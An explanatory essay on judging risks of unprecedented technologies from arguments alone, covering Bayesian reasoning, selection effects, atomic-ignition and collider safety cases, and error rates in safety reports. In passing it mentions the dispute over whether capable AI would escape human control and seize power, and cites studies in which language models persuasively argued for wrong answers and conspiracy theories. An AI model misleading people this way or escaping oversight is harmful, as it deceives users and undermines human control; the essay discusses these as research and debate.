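# Whether convincing arguments can support confident judgements about the risks of unprecedented technologies

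## What it means to rest a risk judgement on an argument

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Most of it rests on experience. An insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of other drivers, and an aviation authority learns about a type of aircraft from its flights. But the risks of some technologies have to be judged before the technologies exist. Physicists have had to decide whether an experiment could destroy the Earth, engineers how often a new kind of reactor would fail, and biologists whether an organism nobody had yet made would spread. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now dispute whether systems more capable than people would escape human control. The estimate in such cases is an argument-based judgement, which rests mainly on reasoning from premises, without a record of similar events or a direct test.

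For example, a company might plan a machine powered by a chemical reaction that nobody has run at full size. A chemist publishes a thirty-page argument that above a certain size the reaction would break out of its vessel and poison the region. Nobody has built such a machine, so there are no accidents to count. Small models can't test the claim because they stay below the size at which the chemist expects trouble, and running the full machine would risk the disaster the chemist predicts. Other chemists check the argument and can't find a mistake. The nearest town then has to decide how worried to be based on the argument and the fact that nobody has found a mistake in it.

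Normally the town would have something besides the argument to rely on. The most familiar example is a reference class, the set of past events whose frequency an analyst uses to estimate the chance of a new one. Past house fires are a good reference class for the next house fire. For the machine, an analyst could choose new chemical plants, new sources of power, or projects that a qualified person warned against, and each would give a different frequency.

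A tested theory can substitute for a track record. An engineer can calculate the load that a bridge of a new shape will bear because the same mechanics has proved accurate for thousands of other structures. The theory of the machine's reaction, however, has been confirmed only at small sizes. Engineers can also test valves, seals and alarms separately and combine their failure rates, but the resulting estimate covers only the failures that someone thought to list.

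If none of those options is available, the town could ask a person with a good track record. Such a record depends on feedback, which means outcomes that come soon and clearly enough to show whether a judgement was right. A weather forecaster gets feedback every morning, but nobody has had any about this machine. Whether expertise can form without feedback is a large, separate question.

An unprecedented technology is one so unlike earlier ones that their record is a poor guide to its risks. This is a matter of degree, and in most real cases there is some theory or testing to draw on. The less there is, the more a risk judgement has to rest on the argument.

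### Convincing, sound, and worth acting on

The chemist's argument is convincing, in the sense that informed people find it persuasive after examining it, but it may not be sound. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and readers would have to know more chemistry than anyone knows to be sure of that. They can observe only that they feel convinced. It makes sense to treat this feeling as evidence, much as a doctor treats a positive test result, and to ask how often they would be convinced if the danger were real and how often if it were not.

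The ratio of those two rates is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, then gives

odds after = odds before × (chance of being convinced if the claim is true ÷ chance of being convinced if it is false).

Suppose the town starts with a 1% probability that the machine is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 99, and that an argument like the chemist's would convince its readers 90% of the time if the machine were dangerous. If it would also convince them 30% of the time when the machine was safe, the ratio of the two rates is 3, so the odds become 3 to 99 and the probability rises to about 3%. If it would convince them only 5% of the time when the machine was safe, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 15%.

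| Chance of being convinced if the danger is not real | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1% |
| 30% | 3 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 18 | 15.4% |
| 1% | 90 | 47.6% |

In every row, the reader sees the same thirty pages and finds them equally unanswerable. The results differ only because false arguments of this kind convince readers of this kind more often in some rows than in others. The results also depend on the prior. With a prior of 10%, the same ratios of 3 and 18 lead to probabilities of 25% and 67%.

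Someone who puts the probability that the machine is dangerous at 3% is far from believing that it is, but may still have reason enough to delay it. Few people would board an aircraft with a 3% chance of crashing. The decision depends on what could be lost and what delay would cost, and the formula includes neither. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, separates belief from action in this way in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He rejects the claim that training will inevitably lead powerful AI systems to seize control, and complains that its supporters mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He still thinks the risk is real, and favours limited rules now while people look for evidence that could justify stronger ones. His position is coherent, though he has an interest in how strict the rules are because his company would be subject to them.

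### How often false arguments convince

Measuring the rate in the left-hand column would require a set of arguments for technological dangers, all of similar quality, and knowledge of whether each danger was real. No such set exists for unprecedented technologies. Psychologists have measured a similar rate in cases where the truth is known.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to answer two-option quiz questions while a persuader in a chat window argued for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders, who were also paid for success, succeeded 85% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 35% when arguing for the wrong one. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, the figures were 89% and 46%. These figures don't measure the effect of argument alone, since with only two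 options many people would have picked the same answer unaided. Taken at face value, they mean that humans succeeded about 2.4 times as often with right answers as with wrong ones, and the model about 1.9 times as often, so being persuaded by the model was weaker evidence that an answer was right, even though the model was more persuasive.

People can find arguments for false claims as persuasive as arguments against them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had a language model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false. In the experiment that used OpenAI's GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale and arguing against it lowered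 belief by 12.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as better. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, arguing for the theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by about 11. So being convinced is better evidence when someone checks that the premises are accurate. Specialists with a month to read might well do better than these members of the public did in a short chat, but they couldn't look up the answer either if they were judging a machine nobody has built.

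Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers followed the model less as the quiz went on and they learned that it was unreliable. The chemist's readers get no such feedback.

### Selection

Even a reader who knew how often a single false argument convinces people would have to adjust that figure, because the arguments that reach readers are not a random sample. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, landing heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the reporter chose those three flips in advance, the chance that the coin favours heads is 8 in 9. If the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 1 in 17. The report is true in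 both cases, so the listener also has to consider how the reporter chose which flips to mention.

Something similar happens to arguments about danger. Suppose twenty people independently try to build a case against a machine that is in fact safe, and each has a 5% chance of producing something convincing. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If only a successful case gets written up and repeated, the town has a 64% chance of hearing a convincing argument even when the machine is safe. Hearing one should therefore raise the town's probability of danger from 1% to about 1.5%, well below 15%.

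Selection also affects who finishes reading an argument. If an argument has five steps and four in five readers accept each one, only about a third will reach the end, because those who reject a step usually stop there. Nearly everyone who knows the whole argument will therefore believe it, while each sceptic will have an objection that most other readers think is mistaken. Believers can then report in good faith that people who study the question agree with them, but this would be equally true if the conclusion were false.

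A weak argument can count against its own conclusion. In *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, Gwern models arguments as random draws from a distribution whose average the reader is trying to estimate. Once the reader accounts for someone withholding some of the draws, a poor argument for a claim can rationally lower belief in it, because if it was the best available, the rest must be worse. A post at Econlib states the same idea as a rule of thumb, that a brilliant person's argument should persuade us only if it is better than we would expect from someone so brilliant.

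Anyone can dismiss an unwelcome argument by saying that somebody selected it, and Yudkowsky warns against doing so. He advises being most careful when hearing one side of a question for the first time. A reader who already knows both sides has no reason to imagine hidden rebuttals.

### Declining to be persuaded

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes an extreme distrust of arguments. When young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's books, which rewrote ancient history, and found them obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive. Their theories could not all be true, so he concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in this field and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.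 In the terms above, his likelihood ratio for ancient history was 1, so finding an argument convincing did not change his prior. Alexander thinks most people are right to treat most strange arguments this way, since any fluent salesman could exploit someone who accepted every argument they could not refute.

This is good advice for ancient history, but it works less well for the machine. Alexander could defer to scholars who had spent their careers checking claims like Velikovsky's against inscriptions and pottery. If no such experts exist for a new technology, anyone who declines to be persuaded is relying on a prior that nobody has checked either.

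Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offers a milder policy in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). Sequence thinking follows a single chain of the form "A, and B, and C, therefore X", multiplying best guesses and accepting the result. Cluster thinking considers the decision from several rough perspectives, such as expert opinion, the history of similar plans and an explicit calculation. It limits the weight of each perspective according to its robustness, by which Karnofsky means roughly the odds that its conclusion would survive more information and thought. The limit applies no matter how large the stakes are according to a fragile calculation.

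Karnofsky's main objection to sequence thinking is that one bad link ruins it. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, which rests on ten propositions, each given a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of them should have been given 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had left out an eleventh condition that was very unlikely to hold, the answer would be wrong by orders of magnitude, however carefully he had assessed the other links. (The physicists' cases come with a formula for the chance that an argument is flawed in this way.) This is why Karnofsky has said that he sees no problem with someone's reasoning but is not giving it much weight. To give it more, he would need the uncertainty to be reduced, which takes more than failing to find errors.

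Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, but he says it may leave beliefs unsettled. It also needs perspectives beyond a single argument. The town lacks expert opinion on the machine and a record of similar projects, so its cluster may consist of the chemist's argument and a few loose analogies.

Ignoring good arguments also has drawbacks. Alexander grants that people who never learn the helplessness he describes are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but also that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false. Karnofsky lists ideas that he first took for naive chains of logic and later judged extremely important, including the gains from letting workers migrate and some views about global catastrophes. He had underestimated how much work lay behind them. He adds that in parts of science and engineering, a long chain of logic can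 be so well understood that it should be enough to settle a question by itself.

Those arguments differ from Velikovsky's mostly in how people have tested them. The town could ask for measurements of the reaction at several small sizes, to see whether it changes as the chemist's theory predicts. It could also pay the company's own chemists to look for flaws in the argument, and find out whether someone starting from different premises predicts the same danger. A false argument would often fail at least one of these tests, so an argument that passes them all is less likely to be convincing if false, and the town moves to a lower row of the table.

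### Doubt about danger is not evidence of safety

If the town instead decides that the chemist's argument is worth nothing, its estimate returns to 1%, with no reason to go lower. People often miss this step. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of radical new technologies, that destruction is easier to describe than the ways things hold together, and that the danger of AI ending humanity is therefore one distant possibility among many. Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), replied that "it will be fine" does not follow from "we have no idea". If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it would do. Cowen's remark about destruction gives a good reason to expect a surplus of convincing false alarms, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1 but gives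 no reason to go below the prior.

An unconvincing argument for a danger should lower the probability of that danger much only if a real danger would probably have produced a better argument. With the rates of 90% and 30% used above, a reader who finds the argument unconvincing should lower their probability from 1% to about 0.14%. If a real danger would yield a convincing argument only 40% of the time, because nobody yet understands the technology, the probability should fall only to about 0.86%.

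Alexander describes arguments over the prior as a game his readers know as reference class tennis. One player observes that there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, so the rate is about 0%. The other answers that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and the earlier one vanished each time, so the rate is about 100%. A palaeontologist might dispute the second count, but the difficulty doesn't depend on it. Past frequencies cannot settle whether AI belongs with the printing press or with *Homo erectus*, so that choice needs an argument. For an unprecedented technology, even an estimate that seems to come directly from the historical record rests on an argument about which record to use.

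## Physics calculations that an experiment would not destroy the Earth

Judgements based on argument should have their best chance of being right in physics, because physical theories have passed more tests than those of most other fields and physicists can repeat one another's calculations. Physicists have relied on such arguments to go ahead with experiments that would have killed everyone if a suspected danger had been real, beginning with the test of the atomic bomb.

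### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists met at Berkeley, California, to study whether a bomb could work by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Edward Teller was already thinking about a fusion bomb, which would use the heat of a fission explosion to join light nuclei and release far more energy. He asked whether that heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause others, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

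Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, did a first calculation. In a 1991 interview included in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

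The best-known version of the calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. For the reaction to spread, fusion has to heat each new region of air faster than the region loses heat. The heat gained depends on how often nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, which nobody had measured. The three physicists estimated it from the size of the nuclei, in effect assuming that any two that touched would react. The region loses heat mainly through radiation. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The physicists compared the rates of gain and loss over a range of temperatures. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor, and the reaction dies out as long as this ratio stays above 1.

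The ratio stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan prints, puts the lowest value at about 1.6 and says the physicists found this a bit uncomfortable given their uncertainties. However, the air would have to reach tens of billions of degrees for the ratio to fall that far, while the centre of the Sun is at tens of millions. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to that temperature at once, because a small volume loses its heat too quickly. In a large volume, the radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more of their energy.

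Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more confident at the start of their report than at the end. In the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they wrote that one effect would make a chain reaction in air "impossible". In the closing paragraphs, they called it unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread and thought unlimited spread even less likely. But they allowed a distant chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had modelled, and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation.

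LA-602 dates from 1946, a year after the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, so the people who approved the test can't have relied on it. They had Bethe's estimates and earlier work by Konopinski, which *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes as showing that ignition could not happen. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, pointing out that nobody could strictly call ignition impossible without measured reaction rates. Enrico Fermi's bets on the end of the world, hours before the test, were a joke. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that he had been completely certain, but Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and understated how much concern there had been.

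Bethe (1946) gave a second argument. The air around a bomb would reach about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees and contains the same elements. If those elements could react explosively at any temperature up to 20 million degrees, the stars would already have used them up. Bethe called this only supplementary evidence, because physicists work out the temperature inside a star from theory too. He also said that anyone planning to test an improved bomb would have to re-examine the question.

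In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under Gregory Breit to redo the whole calculation, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reported computer calculations by the Livermore weapons laboratory that simulated a 375-megaton explosion and assumed that nitrogen nuclei were several times more reactive than their size would suggest. The reactions in the air still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. By then, the argument had the experimental foundation it had lacked in 1946.

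### The "three in a million" story

The novelist Pearl Buck, after talking to Compton, wrote in *The American Weekly* in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had turned out to be more than about three in a million. She reported that the calculated chance was slightly less. Many accounts of this episode take the number that Buck gave as Compton's limit and present it as the physicists' estimate.

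No known calculation produced the three-in-a-million estimate attributed to Compton. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) found no probability in LA-602 or any basis for deriving one. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe about the estimate through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe thought that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never publicly corrected Buck. Later retellings have also changed the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

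When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was not a matter of probabilities and was "simply impossible". He had earlier told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that it was "extremely unlikely", according to Time. By 1975 he had better evidence for the stronger claim. But a calculation can show that something is impossible only if the calculation is correct, and in 1954 physicists at Los Alamos learned that they had made an error in one of theirs.

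### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the nuclear theory but left one reaction out of their model. They assumed that lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb, would contribute nothing, but it supplied most of the energy.

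The people who made this mistake worked at the laboratory that had produced LA-602. They were working in the same branch of physics and had every reason to be careful, because lives were at stake, but they were still wrong by a factor of between two and four. An error of that size in LA-602 could have eliminated the margin of 1.6. However, the margin was that thin at a temperature more than ten thousand times higher than the temperature a bomb gives the air, and such an error could not have closed that gap. Physicists could therefore rule out ignition much more safely than a yield of 15 megatons, even though the same kind of expert did both calculations.

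### The colliders

A particle collider accelerates particles to almost the speed of light and smashes them together. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven in New York State, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up at CERN in Geneva, critics asked whether the collisions could cause any of three catastrophes. Empty space might turn out to be unstable and collapse into a lower-energy state, starting from the point of collision. A collision might also make a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or a strangelet, a small lump of a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

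Kent explains that a strangelet could destroy the Earth only if five things were true: strange matter is stable, negatively charged lumps of it can exist, the collider can make them, they survive being slowed down in the surrounding matter, and they then fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally found the theoretical case against the first three convincing. But strange matter is poorly understood and different models of it disagree, so physicists also looked for evidence that didn't depend on the models.

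One argument that collider experiments are safe relies on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. These have been striking the Earth, the Moon and each other for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago. However, when a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, whatever it produces keeps moving at great speed and might pass through without reacting. A collider's two beams meet head-on and can produce something nearly at rest, which would have more chance to do harm.

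Dar and colleagues tried to close this gap in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Some products of these collisions would also move slowly. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets further, and newly forming stars would absorb them. Dangerous strangelets would destroy those stars, and astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. Dar and colleagues concluded from the observed rate of explosions that the chance of disaster was below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

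By Ord and colleagues' count, the argument needs about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%,

which is more than a million times the risk that the argument was meant to establish. Most errors would not mean that the Earth was in danger, but a reader would need some reason to think so beyond the argument itself.

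The figure was also easy to misread. It is an upper bound on the risk. A larger risk would have left traces that astronomers don't find, but the true risk could be zero. Dar and colleagues said the bound showed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that the bound adds up to a probability of 1 over that period, so it rules out nothing. Brookhaven's own safety reviewers, who had separate bounds based on the survival of the Moon, described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. They withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them. They also said that they had always found the theoretical arguments sufficient, but Kent replied that they had first made a different argument to the public.

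In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in how people had used the cosmic-ray argument. Suppose that natural collisions destroy all but one in a million inhabited planets. The inhabitants of a surviving planet would look back on billions of years without a disaster, just as people on Earth do, and nobody would be left on the other planets to report one. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The flaw matters most for disasters that would leave no observers, since astronomers could still see a disaster that destroyed only a distant star.

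RHIC had been running for five years by then. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect with a model of how planets form, and put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year. The original argument had a flaw that its expert readers had missed, but correcting it did not change the conclusion, unlike at Castle Bravo, where the flaw made the answer wrong. Ord and colleagues add that the corrected argument depends on the new model and most of the old steps, any of which could also be mistaken.

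Physicists had assumed that any tiny black hole made at the LHC would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking's theory predicts, but nobody had ever observed this. In their 2008 safety case, Giddings and Mangano first showed that several different physical theories all imply rapid decay. They then supposed that the black holes were stable after all. Cosmic rays would be making them too, and those could have been harmless to the Earth while the collider's were dangerous only if the black holes lost their electric charge quickly. Known physics suggests that black holes that couldn't decay couldn't lose their charge quickly either.

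Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that both arguments had failed, and calculated how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. Under some assumptions, it would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth's remaining lifetime. Under the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, but astronomers observe that such stars survive far longer than this would allow. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

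### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to account for the chance that an argument is flawed. If a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability assuming the report's argument is sound. The figure can't include the chance that the argument itself is wrong, so the reader has to add it.

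Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the catastrophe can happen in only two ways, and their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. This turns the sum into

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

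where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A).

In their example, the argument looks very solid, so they give it a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. They also think that the catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and give that a probability of 1 in 1,000 as well. The result is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

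or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the argument would be a far better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

The formula also applies to Bethe's remark that ignition is impossible. P(X|A), the probability of ignition if his argument is sound, is zero, but the overall probability P(X) can still be above zero because the argument might be unsound. How far above zero depends on what the reader would believe about ignition without the argument.

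Ord and colleagues support the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw with data on papers that journals have retracted. The raw retraction rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, but Cokol and colleagues estimated in 2007 that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher, though physics may have fewer of them than medicine. Retraction rates are a rough guide, because a safety report that hundreds of worried physicists have read is not a typical paper, and a retracted paper may still have reached the right conclusion.

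P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, matters just as much and is much harder to estimate. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall risk in the example would be only 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use for the LHC, so they work backwards from a limit on acceptable risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in order to run the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They think this would need an argument of its own, and that the safety report should not have been the final assessment.

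A physicist could reasonably answer that 0.15% is not a demanding limit. Even if every argument in the report failed, a disaster would require the collider to be able to make black holes or strangelets, which is speculative, and these would have to behave in the worst possible way. But this is a further argument about safety, and Ord and colleagues complained that nobody had set it out. Kent's limit would be far stricter. He calculates that treating the end of the world consistently with official policy on radiation hazards would mean accepting a risk of no more than about one in a million billion per year, even with no value placed on future generations. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 100 billion. It is hard to imagine a written argument that could justify so much confidence.

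The LHC has been running for years without destroying the Earth. This gives us almost no evidence about which estimate of the risk was better, because survival was nearly certain whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million.

### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To estimate how likely an argument is to fail, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's laws. The model applies the theory to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting the path of an asteroid. The calculation works out what the model implies. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose, and the calculation is correct:

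P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as an example of a failure of theory. In the nineteenth century, Kelvin calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool and got 20 to 40 million years. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, so his colleagues could not have found the problem by checking his work. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, because the physics was known and the designers had left part of it out. Ord and colleagues also class the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found as a failure of the model.

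Calculation errors are more ordinary and easier to count. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill someone, roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. Ord and colleagues suppose that risk analysts are more accurate than this, but not many thousands of times more accurate, and suggest a rate of 1 error in 1,000 simple calculations. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. For nine years, a standard search routine in the Java programming language had a bug that appeared only with very large lists. Kent compared different versions of the strangelet papers and found mistakes in their risk figures.

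The division helps because each kind of error needs a different check. Repeating the sums will catch a slip in the arithmetic but not a missing reaction. A separate model might catch the missing reaction, and an experiment might reveal that the theory is wrong. LA-602 expressed doubt about its model by mentioning a more complicated kind of burning, and about its data by recommending experiments. The Oak Ridge measurements dealt with the data, and Breit's group and computer calculations at Livermore tested the model, but nobody could do the same for strange matter.

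### An argument that something is dangerous

The formula works in the other direction too, although Ord and colleagues mention this only briefly. Suppose an argument concludes that a new technology has a 95% chance of causing a disaster. A reader thinks the argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and would put the danger at 5% if it isn't. The reader's overall probability should be

(0.95 × 0.6) + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.57 + 0.02 = 59%.

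The table compares this with some other cases.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10% |
| 95% | 40% | 5% | 59% |
| 95% | 40% | 50% | 77% |
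| 95% | 80% | 5% | 23% |

A small doubt about an argument can raise a very low risk estimate a thousandfold, but it barely changes a high one. In the fourth row, a 40% doubt lowers the estimate from 95% to 59%. Even a reader who thinks the argument is probably wrong, as in the last row, is left with a 23% risk. But a reader who thinks the argument might well be flawed cannot also keep the 95% estimate.

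If the argument is flawed, the risk is what the reader would believe it to be without the argument, which is close to the prior. A person who thinks that new technologies are usually safe and a person who thinks they are usually dangerous can agree about every step of the argument, and about the chance that it fails, and still end up at 59% and 77%. The reader also has to estimate the 60%. A reader who simply reports how convincing the argument feels has not considered how often false arguments feel that convincing, which the likelihood ratio was meant to take into account.

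### Whether the method proves too much

Critics object that if a tiny chance of error is enough to stop a collider, it should stop everything, since nobody can show with complete certainty that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to do so than not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel out for a collider, because physicists have described specific ways in which turning it on could be disastrous and none in which leaving it off would be.

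The reply works for the pencil, but it leaves open how plausible a mechanism has to be before it counts, and an imaginative person can think of one for almost any experiment. Someone could also argue that cancelling the collider might deprive humanity of knowledge it will need in some later emergency, and although that sounds far-fetched, strangelets do too.

Critics have also objected that uncertainty about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the report's estimate. Ord and colleagues agree in general. But an estimate of one in a billion can hardly fall and has a great deal of room to rise, so averaging it with almost any other value will raise it. For the same reason, doubt about the argument lowers an estimate of 95%.

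Their own argument might also be flawed, as they acknowledge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. The probability in their example would then be

(0.9 × 0.000000001) + (0.1 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in 10 million. This is a tenth of their own figure but still a hundred times the report's.

The sum is correct, but when estimates are averaged in this way, the most alarming one can dominate the answer even if hardly anyone believes it. If a crank says that the collider has a 10% chance of destroying the world, and the reader is 99.9% sure that the crank is wrong, the risk still rises to 1 in 10,000. A search for alarming arguments will usually find some, so a reader who gives each of them a probability that seems safely small, such as 1 in 1,000, will end up afraid of almost everything. The formula can't prevent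 this, because it takes the probabilities as given. Ord and colleagues' figure of 1 in 1,000 at least has support from the retraction data.

### Why independent arguments help

A second argument can reduce the chance of error but never eliminate it. If two safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws would be independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With the figures from the example above, the overall risk would fall from about 1 in a million to about 2 in a billion.

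This is why the structure of an argument matters so much. The strangelet bound is a chain, and one bad step can break it. Giddings and Mangano's arguments about black holes are layers, each of which matters only if the ones before it have failed. Thirty steps that are each 99% reliable have only a 74% chance of all being right, whereas three layers that are each 99% reliable will all fail one time in a million. (Arguments about advanced AI are often chains as well.)

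These figures hold only if the arguments fail independently, and arguments are rarely completely independent. If a tenth of the flaws in the first argument came from a false assumption that the second shared, both would fail about once in 10,000 times instead of once in a million. Giddings and Mangano wrote all three arguments themselves, and although the last one draws on observations of stars, it still depends on a theory of how matter behaves near a black hole. Bethe saw the same problem in his comparison with the stars.

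Ord and colleagues recommend that different people redo the calculations, preferably starting from other theories and models. They also want one team to make an objective assessment while another plays devil's advocate, because people who hope for a particular answer tend to find it. Kent asks for experts with no stake in the experiment, which the colliders' safety reports didn't have, and he wants society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculates the actual one. Otherwise it is too easy to settle on a limit that the calculated risk happens to meet, as Compton's did in Buck's story.

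## Estimating reactor accidents before a major one had happened

In the 1970s, a team in the United States estimated how often a nuclear reactor would melt down, although no commercial reactor of the type they studied had ever done so. They could draw on engineers' plentiful experience of failures in the pumps, valves, pipes and cables that make up a power station. The physicists who wrote the colliders' safety reports, by contrast, had to reason about particles that nobody had ever seen.

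Earlier estimates had been little more than opinion. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts to estimate the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

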